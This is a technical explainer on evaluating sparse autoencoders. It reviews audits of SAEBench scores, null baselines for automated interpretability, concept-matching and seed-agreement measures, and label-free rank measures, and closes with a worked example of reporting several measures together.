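No alternative to the mutual information gap (MIG) or reconstruction error passes all four tests of validity. A valid measure should fall when someone damages the property it measures, stay the same under irrelevant changes, give about zero for a null baseline and predict something useful. For sparse autoencoders (SAEs), classifiers restricted to a few units and scores that match units to labelled concepts do best. Neither evaluates the decoder, so both should be used with a measure of reconstruction.

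### An audit of the standard benchmark

SAEBench is the suite of scores that most researchers use to compare SAE designs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six of them. Three are of kinds already described: sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL, a causal editing test like the one with Paris and Tokyo. The others are:

- **sae-probes**, a version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.
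- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)**, which trains one classifier per class, such as four professions. It then switches off the N units that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more that classifier suffers than the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)**, which trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors. It then switches off the N units most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.

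Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds to measure repeat noise. To compare the scores with a known truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations and checked whether each score ranked them by how well their directions matched the true features. Finally, Chanin followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training. The signal-to-noise figure below is the spread between those four SAEs divided by the jitter from one checkpoint to the next:

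| Score | Repeat noise (% of the score) | Rank correlation with the truth | Signal to noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error | – | – | 14.2 |
| sae-probes, one unit | 0.2% | – | 5.4–6.6 (1–16 units) |
| Sparse probing, one unit | 1.2% | 0.48 to 0.70 | 4.2 |
| RAVEL, main score | 0.2% | – | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | – | 1.8 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 4.4% | 0.65 | 3.5–3.9 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 6.2% | −0.64 | 1.5 |
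| TPP, N = 10 | 39% | −0.03 | 1.1–1.6 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 2.8% | 0.60 | 1.1–1.6 |

If a researcher scores each SAE once, the difference between two SAEs' scores should be at least 3.9 times the standard deviation of repeated runs to stand out from the noise between runs. This minimum is 0.004 for sae-probes with one unit. For TPP at N = 50 it is 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094. Five runs per SAE would reduce the multiple to about 1.5.

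SCR fails most clearly. When it switched off 500 units (N = 500), SAEs closer to the true features scored lower. At the standard setting of N = 10, a perfect SAE built from those features still scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. One plausible reason is that a perfect SAE needs only one unit for gender, so switching off ten also removes nine units that encode something else.

TPP and SCR also fell during training in all four SAEs when N was 50 or more. At N = 10, TPP rose in all four and SCR fell in two. A fall during training is weaker evidence against a score than a negative correlation with the truth, because training could make some property of an SAE worse. At N = 500, TPP fell during training even though it correlated with the truth. However, the correlation was even higher, at 0.71, when Chanin computed TPP on rare features that the SAEs were too small to learn. Chanin included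 those features as a control and expected no correlation. Avoiding both scores seems the right advice.

The sae-probes score did best overall, but it does not detect when an SAE's dictionary directions are wrong. Chanin took a working SAE and shuffled its dictionary directions among its units. Each unit still fired on the same inputs, but the reconstructions became useless. In a smaller version of the benchmark, sae-probes stayed at 0.881 and automated interpretability at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 scored 0.745 on sae-probes, so the trained SAE's margin over this baseline was 0.14, much less than its margin over guessing.

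Probing shows whether one or a few units carry a named concept, which MIG and reconstruction error miss. It needs only yes-or-no labels for that concept, not a full list of factors. However, it becomes uninformative when the task is too easy. With 16 units, almost every synthetic SAE recognised single features with over 99% accuracy, even though the average match between their directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

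### Why squared error separates SAEs so well

Squared error had more than twice the signal-to-noise ratio of sae-probes. This is consistent with the evidence that squared error is a poor guide to meaning, because a high ratio shows that a score gives stable, distinct values to different SAEs, not that the SAE with the better value has better units. Chanin points out that even an arbitrary function of an SAE's units would pass a test of repeatability if it always gave the same answer.

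The four SAEs also differed in k, which directly affects squared error. Two had k = 50 and two had k = 100, and an SAE that uses more units per token can usually reconstruct better. But when L0 is too low, as in the earlier simulation with 50 known features, a wrong dictionary can have a lower error than the true one, and measuring the error more precisely would then make a researcher more confident in the wrong dictionary.

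The more relevant scores are often too noisy to guide small design choices, so precision still matters. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs with three random seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the designs that were clearly larger than chance: four measures of reconstruction, sae-probes with one and with five units, and the main RAVEL score. On several others, including SCR and TPP at N = 10, a different design scored best with each seed.

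### Automated explanations

Automated interpretability is appealing because it aims to measure meaning without labels. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* tests it with a null baseline in which the SAE is trained but the language model is random. Heap and three co-authors trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described 100 units per SAE, then used each description to judge whether marks in new texts showed where the unit fired.

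For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores and similar explained variance. The gap in scores was wider in small models, where the random versions scored lower. Another control gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, so the network received no consistent input. The explanations then did little better than chance, which shows that the score can detect pure noise.

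A random network still gives the same word a similar activation each time. An SAE can therefore learn a unit that fires only on "the", and a language model can describe that unit perfectly. A high score shows that the unit is easy to describe, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has found something the network learned.

The entropy of the words that activate a unit helps distinguish these cases. A unit that fires only on "the" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on 16 different words has 4 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if units there respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Entropy is not a sufficient score on its own, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. But a unit with both high entropy and an accurate description is unlikely to be noise or a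 single-word detector.

### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared SAE units with labels people had given to images. They used bird photographs labelled for details such as belly pattern, and everyday scenes labelled for the objects in them. For each label, their method finds up to three units that together fire on the images with that label, and computes the combination's F1 score. The matching score is the average of these F1 scores over the labels.

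Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a striped belly. One unit fires on 50 of them, a second fires on the other 50, and neither fires on anything else. Each unit alone has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 score of 0.67. Together they have an F1 score of 1. The mutual information gap for striped bellies would be 0 because both units carry the same amount of information about them, so a researcher could not tell from the gap that the pair represents the concept perfectly.

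Klotz and colleagues then applied several scores to trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activations. Their matching score dropped clearly for the untrained SAE and the random activations. The existing scores did worse:

- **MS**, which measures how similar the images that activate a unit are, hardly changed.
- **FMS**, which measures how well individual units predict labels, hardly changed on the birds but did separate the conditions on the everyday scenes.
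- **CKNNA**, which measures whether images that are close together in the original model stay close in the SAE, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

The CKNNA result may be correct for the property it measures, since random projections can preserve distances well, but it shows that preserving neighbours is a bad substitute for interpretability. The comparison also somewhat favours the new score. Klotz and colleagues designed both the score and the test, and they acknowledge that MS and FMS were not meant for grading a whole SAE. An untrained SAE is also an easier baseline to beat than one with a frozen encoder or decoder.

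The matching score is above zero even when nothing has been learned. A unit that fires on every image has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p) for a label present in a proportion p of images, which is 0.18 when 10% of images have the label and 0.67 when 50% do. Larger dictionaries also have more units that could match a label by chance. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score of an untrained SAE of the same size.

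A unit that fires on roads can still match the label "car" fairly well, because roads and cars are correlated. To detect this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one labelled property at a time, for example removing a car and leaving the road. Their second score, TAPAScore, measures whether the matched units switch on or off as they should. It was near zero for both baselines.

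On everyday scenes, as SAEs grew beyond about 1,000 units, matching levelled off or kept improving, while TAPAScore fell in three of the four designs. Across those SAEs, the correlation between the two scores was close to zero when several units could match a label, and negative when only one could. A good match is therefore not enough without the edited images. Both scores also depend on the labels, so a unit for an unlabelled concept doesn't raise either score.

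### Agreement between training runs

If an SAE finds features that are really in the language model, training it again from a different random start should give the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the units of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

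Two SAEs with 32,768 units each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of their units, and two with about 131,000 units each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even in a comparison of nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the units in each had no counterpart in any of the others.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report an average similarity of about 0.80 over all pairs of decoder directions, a version of MCC, for TopK SAEs on the same language model. This average isn't directly comparable with the 42% share, because the two are different quantities, the SAEs differed in width and layer, and Song and colleagues chose the settings of each design to maximise agreement. The papers also disagree about which designs are more stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK, and Song and colleagues found the reverse.

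The value of this average expected by chance depends on the number of dimensions. For 16,384 random directions in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best matches have a similarity of roughly 0.15, so 0.80 is far above chance. But Song and colleagues also ran a simulation with 16 features in 8 dimensions, where the directions of a ReLU SAE matched the true ones with a similarity of 0.63 and those of a TopK SAE with 0.97. By a rough calculation, random directions would reach about 0.6 there, so the ReLU SAE had learned almost nothing about the features.

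Seed agreement can expose a failure that barely shows up in reconstruction error. In Korznikov and colleagues' soft-frozen SAEs, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, yet explained variance was close to normal. Suppose two such SAEs with different seeds each have a unit turned as far as this limit allows towards the same feature, and the feature and the two starts are all at right angles to one another. Each unit would have a similarity of 0.6 with the feature, so the units' similarity with each other would be 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, below the 0.7 threshold.

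The measure also changes with the amount of training data. When Ghosh and colleagues increased the data from 5 million to 50 million tokens, the share of units with a close match in their 500-million-token SAE rose from 2% to 29%, while sparse probing accuracy stayed broadly the same.

Agreement between runs can understate quality when an SAE has more units than it needs. In another simulation by Song and colleagues, SAEs with 160 units matched 80 true features at 0.95, but two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the spare units gave each run several acceptable ways to represent the same feature. Agreement is also lower for rare features. In the TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest units and 0.96 for the most frequent.

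In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 to find out what the unstable units are. On average, a unit had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, but most units reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable units fired less often, and removing them reduced explained variance less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Taken together, though, their directions spanned much the same subspace in each run. The runs seem to have found the same subspace and divided it along different axes, as with the rotated factors a and b. An unstable unit is therefore not necessarily noise, although it should not be treated as the one correct feature.

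High agreement doesn't prove that a dictionary is correct either, because absorption or a low L0 may favor the same wrong dictionary in every run. Agreement can also come from a shared starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same random seed, which makes agreement among those SAEs weak evidence.

### Rank and dimension without labels

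Some measures describe the whole representation and need neither labels nor a second run. Effective rank, also called RankMe, estimates how many directions a representation uses. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of the table of codes, and p_i is σ_i divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

Effective rank is 10 when ten singular values are equal, and 3 when three are equal and the other seven are zero. A ten-unit VAE whose means vary in only three units therefore has an effective rank of at most about 3. Such a model can still have a high MIG, for instance when one unit encodes several factors.

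Effective rank fails the first and third tests as a measure of disentanglement. Rotating a representation leaves its singular values unchanged, so the mixed pair (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 has the same effective rank as a and b. Ten units of independent noise with equal variance have an effective rank of 10, the highest possible for ten units.

Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested whether such measures at least predict usefulness. They collected 260 vision models and measured how accurately a linear classifier on each representation could label six image datasets. Across all models, the rank correlation between effective rank and accuracy ranged from only 0.09 to 0.46. Within four families of architecture, it was positive and significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset.

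Model size may explain much of the correlation between effective rank and accuracy. Larger models usually have more units, which allows a higher rank, and are often more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided effective rank by the number of units, the correlation was significantly positive in only one of the 24 combinations and significantly negative in eight.

Intrinsic dimension did better. It is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the data, estimated from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. Lower values went with higher accuracy on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. After a correction for model size, this held on five of the six. But for ResNets, a common family of image models, the relationship was not significant on four of the datasets.

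A high rank and a low intrinsic dimension can both be good because they measure different things. A curve that winds through ten dimensions can have an effective rank near 10, but one number is enough to locate a point along it. Rotating a representation changes neither measure, so they can't be used to determine what a unit means. They are most useful for detecting a representation that has collapsed into a few directions, or for comparing models of the same family and size.

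### Reporting the measurements together

These measurements fail in different ways, so using several together can locate a fault that each would miss alone. Suppose a network's activation is the sum of up to three directions at right angles, one for hearts, one for the right-hand side and one for red. Each is present in half of the images, independently of the others. An SAE has eight units but may use only two per image. If each factor had its own unit, a red heart on the right would need three, so training merges shape and position. One live unit then fires on red images, and the other three fire on squares on the right, hearts on the left and hearts on the right, respectively.

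A researcher who doesn't know this would first compute the mutual information, in bits, between each unit and each factor:

| Unit | Firing rate | Colour | Side | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 25% | 0 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 5 to 8 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The report would then contain five rows. The frozen-decoder figure is invented, and the others follow from the example if a second run merges shape with colour instead of side:

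| Measurement | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Explained variance | 100%, against 70% with a frozen decoder |
| MIG, with the matrix above | 0.33 |
| Firing-rate histogram | One unit at 50%, three at 25%, four at 0% |
| Seed agreement | 3 of 4 live units by decoder direction, 0 of 4 by the images they fire on |
| Task: recognising hearts | 75% accuracy from the best unit, 100% from all units |

Reconstruction is perfect and well above its baseline, so the first row shows no problem. The MIG is low, and the matrix shows that this is due to shape and side. The task result shows that the units have kept the information about shape, because all of them together identify every heart. The matrix alone could not establish this, because three units with 0.31 bits each could be poor detectors that have lost most of the information.

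The histogram also rules out a shortage of units as the reason the SAE merged factors, because half of its units never fire. Someone who saw only the histogram could have concluded that the dead units were the problem.

Seed agreement shows that the merger of shape and side is arbitrary. If the data had forced them together, the second run should have merged them too, but it did not. The two runs look similar when compared by decoder direction, which is identical in three of the four pairs of units. However, no unit in one run fires on the same images as any unit in the other.

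The remaining possible cause is the limit of two active units per image. Raising it to three would let the SAE represent every image with one unit per factor. But the merged dictionary would still have no reconstruction error, so the SAE might learn it instead. To check, the researcher would have to retrain the SAE and compute the matrix and the seed agreement again.
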